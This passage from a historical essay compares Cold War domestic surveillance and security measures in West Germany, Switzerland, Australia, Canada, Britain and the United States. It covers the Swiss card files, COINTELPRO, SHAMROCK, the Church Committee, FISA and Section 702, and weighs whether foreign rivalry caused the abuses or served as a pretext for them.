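Her victory helped relatively few people. As Law and Pluralism's *Vogt v. Germany* notes, the treaty gives no right to be hired, so the ruling protected employees whom the state dismissed but not applicants whom it refused. By the government's figures, it covered 265 people and left out 1,250. The ruling also came late, after the last two states with routine checks, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, had abandoned them in 1991. Kingreen (2025) writes in *Niemals geht man so ganz* that routine checks have since returned, and doubts that the 1975 decision is a good guide to whether they are lawful.

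### Switzerland: a neutral country's card index

Switzerland belonged to neither alliance, and its citizens could force a national vote on laws they disliked. Yet for its size, Switzerland compiled one of the largest collections of files of any democracy. The federal police acted mainly under government decrees rather than a statute that parliament had debated. Cantonal police, foreign services and private informers supplied them with information.

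A Swiss parliamentary commission discovered the files while examining the justice department. The minister, Elisabeth Kopp, had resigned after admitting that she had warned her husband about an inquiry into a company he was connected with. In November 1989 the commission reported that the federal police held about 900,000 cards. Hirter (1989) summarises its findings in *Bericht der PUK zur systematischen Sammlung von Fichen im Schweizer Staatsschutz*. About a quarter of the cards were on Swiss citizens living in the country, another quarter on resident foreigners, a tenth on organisations, and the rest on foreigners living elsewhere. If each resident's card stood for a different person, the police had a card on roughly one resident in 15. Some entries came from anonymous denunciations. Nobody checked the information or removed it after a set time, and the commission found the cards full of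 trivia and errors.

Neutrality did not make Swiss officials any less afraid of communism, but fear does not fully explain why they recorded so much harmless activity. In *Fichiert und archiviert*, a study of the files from 1960 to 1990, Büschi (1998) attributes the practice partly to Swiss democracy itself. Because citizens could vote on so many questions, officials tended to think politics consisted entirely of voting, and to see petitions, marches and campaigns outside it as signs of hostility to the state.

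In March 1990 some 35,000 people demonstrated in Bern for the abolition of the political police, according to Swissinfo's *Snooping scandal leads to police shake-up*. Parliament refused, and opponents collected enough signatures for a national vote, but about three-quarters of voters rejected their proposal in 1998. In 2010 parliament's oversight committee examined a newer database of 200,000 people and found that the intelligence service had skipped the required checks for more than half of them. Like the old files, the database contained irrelevant and false entries, despite a law written to prevent them.

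### What separates the milder cases from the harsher ones

| Country | Capability | Legal basis | Scale | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Party ban | Act of 1950 | A party of about 7,000 | High Court, then voters |
| Australia | Internment lists | War planning | About 5,600 names in 1955 | Fading fear of war |
| Canada | Detentions of 1946 | Secret emergency order | About a dozen at first | Publicity and trials |
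| Canada | PROFUNC | Emergency powers, if used | 700 to 66,000, depending on the count | A minister, by accident |
| Britain | Vetting | Ministers' rules | A few dozen dismissals early on | Limited scope, advisers |
| Britain | Undercover police | No specific statute until 2000 | Hundreds of groups by 1982 | Activists, then an inquiry |
| West Germany | Party ban and trials | Constitution and criminal law | Over 100,000 investigated | Softer law in 1968 |
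| West Germany | Screening | Civil service law and 1972 decree | 1,250 refusals, 265 dismissals | State governments, then Strasbourg |
| Switzerland | Police files | Mainly government decrees | 900,000 cards | Parliamentary inquiry |

The nearness of the threat explains some of these differences. West Germany, which had the most to fear from a communist neighbour, also acted most harshly against its own communists, prosecuting them, ending careers and banning their party. But Australia, far from the threat, came within 26,000 votes of a ban, and Switzerland, which no one was threatening to invade, kept files on a large share of its population.

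Courts could restrain the government where the constitution gave them grounds to. Australian judges struck down a party ban because Parliament had no clear power to impose one, while German judges, who had a duty to consider party bans, imposed them. Voters were no more reliable than courts. Australians narrowly refused to give their government a new power, and the Swiss voted by a wide margin to let theirs keep an existing one. Both votes kept the status quo, so a referendum may protect liberty best when the government has to ask for a power before using it.

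Party competition restrained security measures in some countries and made them harsher in others. Evatt's campaign probably decided the Australian vote, whereas in the United States competition pushed Truman towards harsher screening. In Britain a Labour government introduced vetting and the Conservatives who followed kept it fairly narrow, so neither party had much to gain from demanding a wider purge.

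The clearest contrast is between open and secret measures. Menzies had to put his ban into a law, so opponents could challenge it within hours. ASIO's internment lists, PROFUNC, the Special Demonstration Squad and the Swiss cards were secret, so nobody outside government could challenge them, and each lasted for years or decades. Three of these were exposed or ended more or less by chance, through a border complaint, an unmasked officer and a minister's telephone call to her husband.

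Five countries are too few to show how much each factor mattered. The comparison also depends on how thoroughly each country's records have been examined. Switzerland may seem worse than its neighbours partly because its parliament opened the filing cabinets and counted the cards, while part of the British record is still closed.

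## Was the rivalry the cause?

Democracies that feared the Soviet Union treated their own residents very differently from one another, so a foreign rival evidently does not by itself determine how a democracy behaves. Scholars disagree about how much a rival contributes, and some think domestic groups caused the harm and used the rival as an excuse.

### The argument that rivalry corrodes democracy

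In *Great-Power Competition Is Bad for Democracy* (July 2022), Brenes and Jackson respond to American politicians who hoped that competing with China and Russia would unite the country. They argue that the Cold War divided it. Anti-communism cost people their jobs and made it easy for opponents to attack trade unions, national health care and full employment as communist. Chinese immigrants had to "confess" to entering the country illegally to secure citizenship, even if they had broken no law. Brenes and Jackson see a similar pattern today. In 2020 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee told candidates to blame China for the coronavirus and call Democrats "soft on China". Brenes and Jackson interpret this as an attempt to keep voters from judging the government on its own record.

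Brenes and Jackson's argument is convincing on loyalty screening, where officials named the Soviet threat as their reason. It is weaker on economic inequality, which kept growing after the Soviet Union collapsed. They also link the rivalry with China to a sharp rise in hate crimes against Asian Americans, but the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in China, explains that rise at least as well.

May (2011) argues in *Security against Democracy* that Cold War habits of self-reliance and suspicion of outsiders taught Americans to fortify their homes and withdraw from public affairs. In a 1980 poll, four in ten said they were "highly fearful" of assault, though only about six people in 1,000 were victims of violent crime. May concedes that the Cold War was "not the sole cause" of this fear. By her own figures, violent crime had roughly tripled since the mid-1960s, so much of the fear can be explained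 without the Cold War.

In their *Daedalus* article *Long War & the Erosion of Democratic Culture*, Crawford and Lutz (2025) explain how a foreign threat might weaken democracy at home. People who feel threatened trust outsiders less, listen less to opponents and want a protector, so they accept powers that they would normally resist. Crawford and Lutz cite the political scientists Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay, who found that danger does little to change the views of people with authoritarian attitudes, because they already favour harsh measures. It is moderates who change their minds, and they can turn support for such measures from a minority view into a majority one.

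Fear of this kind does not require a rival state. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 86 per cent within a week. *It Can Happen Here* (Evangelista, 2025) reports that the government then detained or deported some 5,000 residents of Muslim or Middle Eastern background without due process. Britain interned nearly 2,000 people without trial in Northern Ireland between 1971 and 1975, in response to violence inside its borders.

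Governments have also used force at home when they faced little threat from abroad. Lieberman (2025), in *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States*, classified 86 domestic military deployments by the federal government between the Civil War era and the 1960s. The largest group, 36 deployments, was in labour disputes, where the Army almost always sided with employers. Most of these took place between 1894 and 1910, when the United States had no lasting rivalry with an authoritarian power.

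### Cold War pressure for civil rights

During the Cold War, Black Americans also won the right to attend the same schools as white people and to vote throughout the South. These gains are the best evidence for an argument the historian Hal Brands made in The Japan Times in 2020. He accepted that fears of a new Red Scare were reasonable, but argued that competition can also create "virtuous pressures" for a country to improve itself.

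The Cold War did put pressure on the United States over racial discrimination. Soviet propagandists publicised American racism while the United States was competing for influence in newly independent countries whose people were not white. In December 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court, which was considering school segregation, that racial discrimination was harming the country's foreign relations. When President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 to protect nine Black students, he told the nation that its enemies were "gloating over this incident".

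Mary Dudziak, the historian most closely associated with this argument, makes a narrower claim than people who cite her often suppose. *Geopolitical Rivalry* (Duck of Minerva, 2022) summarises her book *Cold War Civil Rights* as arguing that concern for America's image produced reforms that were less ambitious than earlier demands and focused more on political rights than on jobs and incomes. Mass protest did more than the rivalry to force change.

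The same concern for image also led the US government to act against people who criticised the country abroad. The State Department cancelled the singer Paul Robeson's passport in 1950 and did not restore it until 1958. In 1951 the government prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, a founder of the NAACP, as an unregistered foreign agent over his work for a peace organisation, but a judge acquitted him.

The wish to look good abroad pushes a government to fix only what foreigners can see. In 1961, restaurants refused to serve African diplomats driving from New York to Washington, and the Kennedy administration pressed the owners to change. Foreigners could not see the FBI's letters to activists' husbands or the names on the NSA's lists, so those programmes caused no embarrassment until somebody exposed them. The rivalry could help to desegregate restaurants while the FBI cited it to justify bugging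 Martin Luther King's hotel rooms.

Aaron Friedberg's explanation of why the United States never became a garrison state has a similar limit. He points to Americans' dislike of high taxes and state-run industry, which could restrain a government that wanted a huge army or control of factories but could hardly restrain SHAMROCK, because it needed neither.

### Pretext or cause

The historian Landon Storrs has studied officials who lost their careers in the loyalty investigations. According to Duck of Minerva, many were women, Black, Jewish or socialist. Some lost their careers because of who they were, and others because they worked on programmes for equal rights and economic equality, which conservatives had opposed since President Roosevelt's New Deal reforms of the 1930s. If this is right, the loyalty boards were partly continuing a domestic political dispute in the name of loyalty.

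The dates support Storrs. HUAC started in 1938, nearly a decade before the Cold War, and soon attacked New Deal agencies. In 1943, when the Soviet Union was an American ally, Congress cut off the salaries of three officials whom HUAC's chairman had called subversive. Businesses made such accusations too. May quotes a 1950 advertisement in which private electricity companies, which had long competed with publicly owned power, said they were "battling this move toward a socialistic government".

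An even older hostility lay behind the removal of Japanese Americans. California had passed laws in 1913 and 1920 to stop Japanese immigrants from owning farmland, and in 1924 Congress ended immigration from Japan almost completely. In 1942 Austin Anson, who managed an association of vegetable growers in Salinas, California, admitted to the *Saturday Evening Post* that its members wanted their Japanese competitors gone for selfish reasons and did not want them back when the war ended. Justice Frank Murphy quoted him in his dissent in Fred Korematsu's case.

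Someone who uses a threat as a pretext usually wanted the measure before the threat appeared, chooses targets with little connection to the threat, and still wants the measure after the danger has passed. The growers show all three signs. John McCloy does not fit the description, because he stopped believing in the military case for exclusion once an attack seemed unlikely. Hoover's treatment of King does fit, since he rejected his own analysts' finding that communists had largely failed to influence Black Americans. Presidents Johnson and Nixon are harder to place. They kept asking the CIA for proof of foreign control after it had found none. They may have wanted an excuse, or they may have sincerely believed the agency had missed something.

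A foreign threat could be a cause of repression even when it was also a pretext. Opponents of Japanese immigration had campaigned for about forty years and had won land laws and an immigration ban, but they didn't get American citizens removed from their homes until the three months after Pearl Harbor. Hawaii had no mass removal, even though Japan had attacked it, so mass removal seems to have needed both a frightening enemy and powerful local people who would gain from it, or at least not lose.

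### Foreign threats and centralised power

Political scientists have tested the general claim by comparing many countries. Gibler (2010), in *Outside-In*, proposed that when a country's own territory is threatened, opposition politricians rally to the leader, even in countries that are not democracies, and the leader then uses this support to remove institutions that can block his decisions (veto points). Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, estimated the territorial threat to every democracy with a land neighbour from 1946 to 2016 and found that democracy failed more often where the threat was high. Gibler and Tir (2010), in *Settled Borders and Regime Type*, acknowledged that earlier researchers had mostly failed to show such a link. Some of the causation may also run the other way, because a leader who is already gathering power may pick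 quarrels with his neighbours.

The idea is much older than the statistics. According to *The National Interest*, Alexander Hamilton argued in the *Federalist Papers* that Britain owed much of its liberty to being an island, which spared it the large armies of continental Europe.

On this theory the United States should have been among the safest democracies, because the Soviet Union never threatened to seize its land. It was safe in the sense that its elections and courts survived and no president abolished Congress's power to stop him. West Germany did face the kind of threat the theory describes, with a hostile army on its border, but it remained a democracy too. The studies measure whether democratic institutions break down. A government can open a quarter of a million letters while those institutions survive, so the studies offer little evidence about the kind of harm that most of the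 American programmes did.

Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, measured harm more directly, using data on political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings in developing countries from 1980 to 2016. They combined rivalries, territorial disputes, neighbours' military spending and other signs of danger into one measure of threat, then separated two effects of threats on repression. Threats increased repression by giving leaders cover to attack their opponents, but also reduced it by pushing governments to collect more taxes and build a stronger administration. A government that can pay and supervise its police is better able to stop them from abusing people.

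That second effect probably did not help rich democracies. Their governments could already pay and supervise their officials, and senior officials had approved the main abuses in the American record. For the NSA, stronger administration meant computers that made Americans' telegrams easier to search.

Older democracies may recover better from these threats. Crawford and Lutz cite research by Michael Masterson, who found that threats increase public support for authoritarian measures in both old and new democracies, but that old ones withstand the shock and the support then shrinks. In *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion* (2014), Weeks argued that threats are more likely to change political attitudes in non-democracies, where leaders have more freedom to exaggerate them. A democracy's press and opposition can contradict an exaggerated threat only if they have the facts. The CIA's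 reports that foreign powers did not control the antiwar movement were secret, so Johnson's and Nixon's critics could not cite them.

### The Supreme Court in wartime

Many lawyers believe that judges give way to the government in wartime, and they usually cite *Korematsu*. Epstein, Ho and colleagues, in *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, objected that nearly all the evidence for this belief came from a handful of famous cases. They collected all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases the Court decided between its 1941 and 2001 terms. The Court decided 23 per cent of them during a war, which they defined as the Second World War or the wars in Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf and Afghanistan.

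The justices and the disputes before them changed over time, so the researchers matched wartime cases with peacetime ones that were similar in the Court's political leaning, the importance of the case, the lower court's ruling and the year. In cases unconnected with the war, people who claimed a violation of their rights were about ten percentage points less likely to win while a war was going on. That is a large difference, since such people have won about half of their cases on average since 1953. The effect was strong in the Second World War and small during Vietnam. It also appeared in cases about race and sex discrimination, which is evidence against the view that wars generally lead courts to protect minorities.

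War had no detectable effect on how judges ruled in the 62 cases that arose directly from a war, such as those about the draft or the removal of Japanese Americans. This is surprising because people who think judges defer to the government in wartime expect the strongest effect in these cases.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that in war-related cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress authorised the government's action. The Endo decision fits this well because it avoided the constitutional question.

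The result is less solid than it looks because it rests on only 62 cases. If half of them came during a war and half afterwards, chance alone could produce a gap of about 25 percentage points, so a ten-point effect would be easy to miss. The method also counts the years between the Korean and Vietnam wars as peace, so any deference caused by the Cold War itself would be hidden in the peacetime cases.

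*Voting For The President* (Howell and Ahmed, 2012) studied Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government, a cabinet member or the president was a party. Justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars. The effect was 15 points in cases about the meaning of a statute, but there was no effect in cases about the Constitution. Other courts may behave differently. The paper cites a study by Tom Clark of non-criminal cases in the federal appeals courts, which found that judges were more likely to rule against the government in wartime.

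### The ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. People are by then used to the larger government, and the next crisis starts from a higher level. The political scientist Clinton Rossiter had similarly argued that wars increased presidents' power "more often than not permanently".

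The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule replied that Congress and the courts take back their authority once peace returns. They also asked why powers should expand easily and then persist, when the same legislators, judges and voters are free to reverse them. The history of American free speech law supports their view. The Supreme Court upheld Eugene Debs's ten-year sentence for an antiwar speech in 1919, but by 1969 it was protecting even speakers who advocated breaking the law, unless they were inciting people to do so immediately.

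The evidence from the courts mostly supports Posner and Vermeule. Howell and Ahmed found that the justices' support for the president fell at the end of a war by almost as much as it had risen at the start. Levey (2013) found that the Supreme Court became more conservative on civil liberties after the 2001 attacks, but only for two terms.

Court decisions are a good measure of powers the public knows about, but Congress and the courts cannot take back a power they have never heard of. Secrecy is therefore the mechanism Posner and Vermeule thought was missing from the argument that wartime powers outlast wars. Nobody outside the government could reverse SHAMROCK when the war ended, and Hoover kept his detention list after the Attorney General ordered him to stop using it. Open powers can also last if lawmakers leave them in place. In 2025 President Trump used the 1798 law on enemy aliens,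 last used in the Second World War, to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, although the country was not at war.

### The cases nobody records

This evidence depends on what people wrote down and others later found. Abuses leave victims, lawsuits and files, but an official who decides against a programme may leave no record. NSA staff turned down some of the names the Justice Department sent, and nobody recorded the refusals. In October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came closest to nuclear war, President Kennedy did not use the FBI's list of people to arrest. Histories of civil liberties rarely mention that decision.

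Court records have the same weakness. Howell and Ahmed note that judges may put off difficult cases until a war is over. The Supreme Court did not rule against Hawaii's military trials until 1946, after World War II had ended.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because the NSA destroyed its drug reports and historians cannot count programmes that nobody has discovered. It is impossible to say which bias is larger. Cases in which a democracy had both a rival and an abuse cannot show whether the rivalry caused the abuse, so the most useful evidence comes from comparing one country or agency before and after a threat appeared.

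### Which programmes needed a rival

After Harlan Fiske Stone confined the FBI to investigating crimes in 1924, it did comparatively little political intelligence work for about a decade. In 1936 Roosevelt, worried about fascist and communist movements with foreign connections, asked Hoover for general intelligence about them, and the bureau's files on lawful political activity then grew rapidly. Hoover had been collecting the names of radicals since 1919, so the growth came more from the president's permission than from a change in Hoover's aims.

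The rivalry was most clearly necessary for interception. Without the war and the Cold War, the Army would have had no reason to ask for foreign telegrams, and the NSA would have had no tapes to search for Americans' names. The rivalry only partly explains loyalty screening. Soviet spies gave Truman a good reason for some checks on government employees, but pressure from Republicans helps explain why he screened the whole civil service when Britain did not.

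The Army's files on civilians probably had the least to do with the Soviet rivalry. Commanders expected to send troops into American cities again, and they would have wanted information about the people there even if Moscow had no interest in those people.

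## How the programmes ended and what survived

By 1975, US agencies had shut down almost all of the secret programmes they had turned on Americans, although the United States was still competing with the Soviet Union. The table lists these programmes, with some public measures for comparison, roughly in the order they ended.

| Programme | Years | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution of antiwar speech | 1917–21 | The end of the war |
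| Exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast | 1942–44 | A fading threat, an election and an imminent court ruling |
| Military access to census returns | 1942–47 | The law expired |
| Loyalty screening | 1947 onwards | Nothing, though Supreme Court rulings narrowed it |
| FBI mail opening | 1940–66 | Hoover's fear of exposure |
| FBI detention lists | 1939–71 | Congress, though the FBI renamed the list |
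| COINTELPRO | 1956–71 | A burglary |
| Army files on civilians | 1965–71 | A magazine article, then the Senate |
| CIA mail opening | 1953–73 | A postal official who wanted higher approval |
| NSA drug monitoring | 1970–73 | Agency lawyers' doubts |
| NSA watch lists | early 1960s–1973 | A court ruling and a new director |
| Operation CHAOS | 1967–74 | The end of the protests, and internal doubts |
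| SHAMROCK | 1945–75 | The Defense Secretary, during a Senate inquiry |

The public measures that depended on a war ended within about five years. The nine secret programmes lasted a median of 15 years, and no court ordered the government to stop any of them. Eight of the nine ended between 1971 and 1975. The Vietnam War was winding down and relations with Moscow were improving, which helps to explain why the CIA closed CHAOS. But SHAMROCK had continued through several earlier periods of better relations. The NSA told the Church Committee that it ended SHAMROCK because the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and the risk of exposure had grown.

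### The exposures of 1970 to 1975

Early in 1968 Christopher Pyle, a captain who taught Army intelligence officers, saw a stack of computer punch cards about ordinary Americans while touring an Army office. Most of them had only attended a college talk, a church meeting or some other gathering of more than 20 people. According to Common Dreams (2020), he told a fellow instructor that he would write an article about it when he left the Army. *The New York Times* turned the article down, but *The Washington Monthly*, a small magazine, published it in January 1970, and 41 newspapers also carried it. That October, The Harvard Crimson (1970) explained that the story was news because Americans had known that the Army kept files on politically suspect South Vietnamese, but had felt reasonably sure that it kept none on Americans.

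Other former agents came forward, and Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina opened an inquiry. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Army Surveillance of Civilians* describes how his staff had to translate Army print-outs from "computerese". The staff also removed personal details so that the senators would not invade people's privacy again. In 1971 a Defense Department directive restricted what the armed services could collect on civilians. The NSA's security office later destroyed about 2,800 files under that directive.

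The next exposure came from a burglary on the night of 8 March 1971. While much of the country was following a heavyweight title fight, eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took its files. They posted copies to members of Congress and newspapers, and *The Washington Post* published a story over the Attorney General's objections. One memo recommended more interviews with dissenters, partly to convince them that "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another was headed COINTELPRO, with no explanation of the term.

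Hoover closed the COINTELPRO programmes seven weeks after the burglary, citing security, but reserved the right to approve further actions case by case. Carl Stern, a television reporter, saw the word COINTELPRO, asked the FBI what it meant, and sued when it would not tell him. He got the first documents in December 1973. The FBI never charged the burglars, and most of them kept their involvement secret until 2014.

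On 22 December 1974, a front-page article by Seymour Hersh in *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. The agency had already compiled much of this information itself. In May 1973 its director, James Schlesinger, had discovered that the agency had helped one of the Watergate burglars, and he ordered employees to report anything they knew of that might fall outside its charter. Their replies filled nearly 700 pages. The CIA had closed CHAOS nine months before Hersh's article, but the article made the programme impossible for Congress to ignore. Schlesinger, by then Defense Secretary, ended SHAMROCK in May 1975.

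President Gerald Ford appointed the Rockefeller Commission in January 1975. The Senate did not want to leave the investigation to a body chosen by the White House, so on 27 January it created its own committee under Frank Church of Idaho. Over 15 months, the committee used the agencies' own documents to establish facts that no journalist had reported. For example, it found that for at least 13 years one or more CIA employees had worked full time in the NSA's files on Americans without NSA supervision. One of them remembered looking up civil rights and antiwar leaders.

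The committee also learned that in the 1960s the NSA had put a writer on a watch list when he was about to publish a book about the agency. Its director suggested planting hostile reviews, and officials discussed breaking into the writer's home, but they did neither. When they studied the manuscript, they found that nearly all of it came from public sources.

The Church Committee had less influence over what came next. In December 1975 gunmen in Athens murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's chief there. Officials in Washington blamed the public exposure of the agencies' secrets, although a magazine had published his name well before the committee reported. The following month the House voted to suppress its own committee's report on the agencies. In April 1976 the Church Committee made 96 recommendations about Americans' rights, including laws to define what each agency could do at home. Congress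 debated such a general charter for several years but never passed one.

### The Keith ruling and the watch lists

The NSA abandoned its watch lists of protesters before any journalist or senator had heard of them, after a chain of events that began with a bombing case in Michigan. Prosecutors charged three radicals with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor. The defendants asked whether the government had listened to their conversations. Attorney General John Mitchell replied that he had approved wiretaps without a warrant to protect the country from domestic organisations that wanted to "attack and subvert" the government. Judge Damon Keith ruled the wiretaps unlawful and ordered the government to hand over what it had heard. The government challenged his order in what became known as the Keith case.

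On 19 June 1972 all eight justices who took part ruled against the government. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, rejected three arguments for exempting domestic security from the warrant rule. The government said it was gathering intelligence, not evidence for a trial. Powell answered that this made abuse more likely, because "domestic security" was a vague idea and officials would be tempted to use such surveillance to watch political dissent. The government also said judges could not understand such matters. Powell replied that if a threat was too subtle for senior officials to explain to a court, one might doubt whether they had probable cause. The government's third argument was that secrets might leak, and Powell answered that judges already handled secrets in espionage cases.

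Powell also wrote that a judge should rule beforehand because a court that reviews surveillance only afterwards never sees the cases that do not lead to a prosecution, which were the great majority. A week later the Court made it harder for people in those cases to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum*, activists argued that the Army's files discouraged them from speaking freely. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the activists could not bring the case without showing a more specific injury.

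The Keith ruling did not cover foreign powers or their agents, and the government tried to argue that other cases fell outside it too. It had tapped the Jewish Defense League, an American group whose attacks on Soviet officials in New York were straining relations with Moscow, and argued that this was a foreign matter. In *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975, on OpenJurist), the appeals court held that the government needed a warrant because the group was neither an agent of a foreign power nor working with one. If the government had won, it might have been able to treat any protest that annoyed a foreign rival as a foreign intelligence matter.

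The Supreme Court's ruling did not mention the NSA, but it meant that defendants could demand records of illegal interceptions and that prosecutors had to ask other agencies whether they had any. In 1973 one such inquiry revealed that the NSA had intercepted messages of defendants whose group the FBI and the Secret Service had put on a watch list in 1971. Henry Petersen, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, had never heard of the watch lists. NSA officials told him on 28 August that they opposed any disclosure, and the government dropped the prosecution.

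General Lew Allen had become the NSA's director on 15 August, and the agency stopped sending out reports from the lists that month. His deputy, Benson Buffham, gave the Church Committee three reasons: the NSA did not know what other agencies were doing with the information, it feared that courts would force it to reveal its methods, and it wanted to be certain that it was acting lawfully. Attorney General Richardson's letter in October made the decision firm. Allen deserves some credit for asking questions that his predecessors had not. But the NSA feared disclosure only because the government wanted to prosecute some of the people on the lists, not just watch them. The committee pointed out that no statute forbade the lists, so the president could have ordered the agency to start again at any time.

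### New rules for detention, the FBI and wiretaps

Congress's first reform was to repeal the Emergency Detention Act in September 1971, after a campaign led by Japanese Americans. The new law, known as the Non-Detention Act, forbids the government to detain citizens except under an Act of Congress, but does not protect foreigners. The FBI decided that the repeal did not stop it from keeping a list of names and, with the Attorney General's approval, turned its Security Index into an "Administrative Index".

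In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that required FBI agents to have specific facts suggesting that a person or group was involved in violence that broke federal law before they could open a full domestic security investigation. The number of domestic security investigations fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by the end of 1976. This was the largest measurable effect of any of the reforms, though the FBI's own growing caution after 1973 accounts for part of it. The guidelines were never law, so later attorneys general could loosen them without asking Congress.

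The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Their members and staff could see secrets that only a handful of legislators had known about before, but they could not tell the public what they learned.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) filled most of the gap that the Keith ruling had left. It set up a secret court of ordinary federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out the procedure. With the Attorney General's approval, an official submits a sworn application that describes the target, the communications sought and how the government will limit what it keeps about Americans. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the telephone line or other facility to be monitored.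 Only the government appears before the judge. The president can authorise surveillance without the court for up to a year if it covers only channels that foreign powers alone use and is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

The Act would have blocked most of MINARET, because it bars the government from treating an American as a foreign agent solely for activities that the First Amendment protects. The Act and the criminal wiretap law also became the only lawful routes for the surveillance the Act covered. But the NSA did not need the court's approval to intercept international radio traffic if it was not targeting a particular person in the United States, so much of its incidental collection carried on as before. The court turned down almost no applications in its first two decades. The judges may have been too lenient, or government lawyers may have learned not to submit weak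 cases. Outsiders could not tell which, because the files were secret.

### Redress and the end of *Korematsu*

Victims of the secret programmes mostly had to sue for themselves. The Socialist Workers Party sued in 1973 and won 264,000 dollars from the government about 13 years later. Japanese Americans persuaded Congress to compensate survivors of wartime internment as a group. The Commission on Wartime Relocation recommended an apology and 20,000 dollars for each survivor, and President Ronald Reagan signed the Civil Liberties Act on 10 August 1988. The government eventually paid about 1.6 billion dollars to more than 82,000 people. The Act did not cover people who had died before Reagan signed it. It also left out most of the roughly 2,000 people of Japanese ancestry whom the United States had brought from Latin America to intern, and a later settlement offered them 5,000 dollars each.

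Some of the evidence for redress came from the archives. Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher who had been held in the camps as a teenager, found a copy of the first version of General DeWitt's report, which he had tried to destroy. Lawyers used it and the Justice Department's own memos to show that the government had misled the Supreme Court. A federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983, but she could not overturn the Supreme Court's ruling, which remained a precedent for another 35 years.

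The Court repudiated that ruling on 26 June 2018, in the same decision that upheld, by five votes to four, President Donald Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* "was gravely wrong the day it was decided". Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority had repeated the old mistake by accepting a claim of national security without examining it. Roberts had a reasonable answer, since keeping foreigners out is legally very different from imprisoning citizens. But Sotomayor had identified a gap in the repudiation, which condemned the camps without saying how hard a court should press the government for evidence the next time it claims a military or security need.

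### After September 2001

The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the best test of the reforms, because the government again wanted to know who at home might be in contact with an enemy abroad. This time the enemy was al-Qaeda, a terrorist network rather than a rival state.

The detention law proved weak. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's vote to use force after the September 11 attacks satisfied it, so the government could hold a citizen captured in Afghanistan, though it had to give him a hearing. The military also held José Padilla, a citizen arrested at a Chicago airport, for three and a half years before prosecutors charged him. Levi's guidelines did not last. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft let FBI agents attend public meetings to look for terrorism without specific suspicion. Late that year an agent photographed people handing out antiwar leaflets in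 Pittsburgh. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the agent's supervisor had sent him there mainly to give him something to do on a slow day.

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without going to the FISA court. The 1978 Act forbade this, but Bush's lawyers argued that his powers as commander in chief overrode it. The oversight committees did little to check the programme, because the administration told only a few of their leaders about it. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, told the vice president in a handwritten letter in 2003 that he could not judge the programme without consulting his staff, and he kept a sealed copy.

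*The New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, after holding the story for a year at the government's request. Courts never settled whether the interception had been legal. An FBI study of the tips the interception had produced up to 2004 found that 1.2 per cent had contributed significantly to finding terrorists. A similar share of the bureau's 1974 domestic intelligence investigations had led to a conviction. In 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies that had helped the government immunity from lawsuits, whereas Forrestal had only been able to give the telegraph companies his word.

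The NSA was also collecting records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls, which showed the numbers, times and lengths but not what people said. From 2006 it had the FISA court's approval, under a section of the Patriot Act that allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted in secret that this could mean everybody's records, on the ground that the agency needed all of them to find the few that mattered. An analyst who had reasonable suspicion about one number could look at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. If every person had called 40 others and none of the lists overlapped, a single suspect would lead to:

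40 + 40² + 40³ = 65,640 people

The court tried to enforce its limits. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been checking new records each day against an alert list of about 17,800 numbers, although only about 1,900 met the standard the court had set. The agency had misdescribed the list to the judges for nearly three years. One judge restricted the programme for several months, but the public knew nothing about any of this.

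In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the phone records programme and much else. The programme had been secret for more than eleven years. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, said it could not find a case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection in June, two years after the disclosure.

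### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The warrantless interception of 2001 partly survived as law. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA, which lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American telephone and internet companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1978 procedure requires a court order for each target, while under Section 702 the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit general rules once a year for choosing targets, limiting the data kept and searching the results. The FISA court approves or corrects these rules. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, almost four times the 2013 figure.

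The government also incidentally collects Americans' messages to and from those targets, and an FBI employee can search them for a person's name or email address without a warrant. Edward Levi and Philip Heymann disagreed before the Church Committee about whether such a search should require a warrant, and the collection has grown much larger since then.

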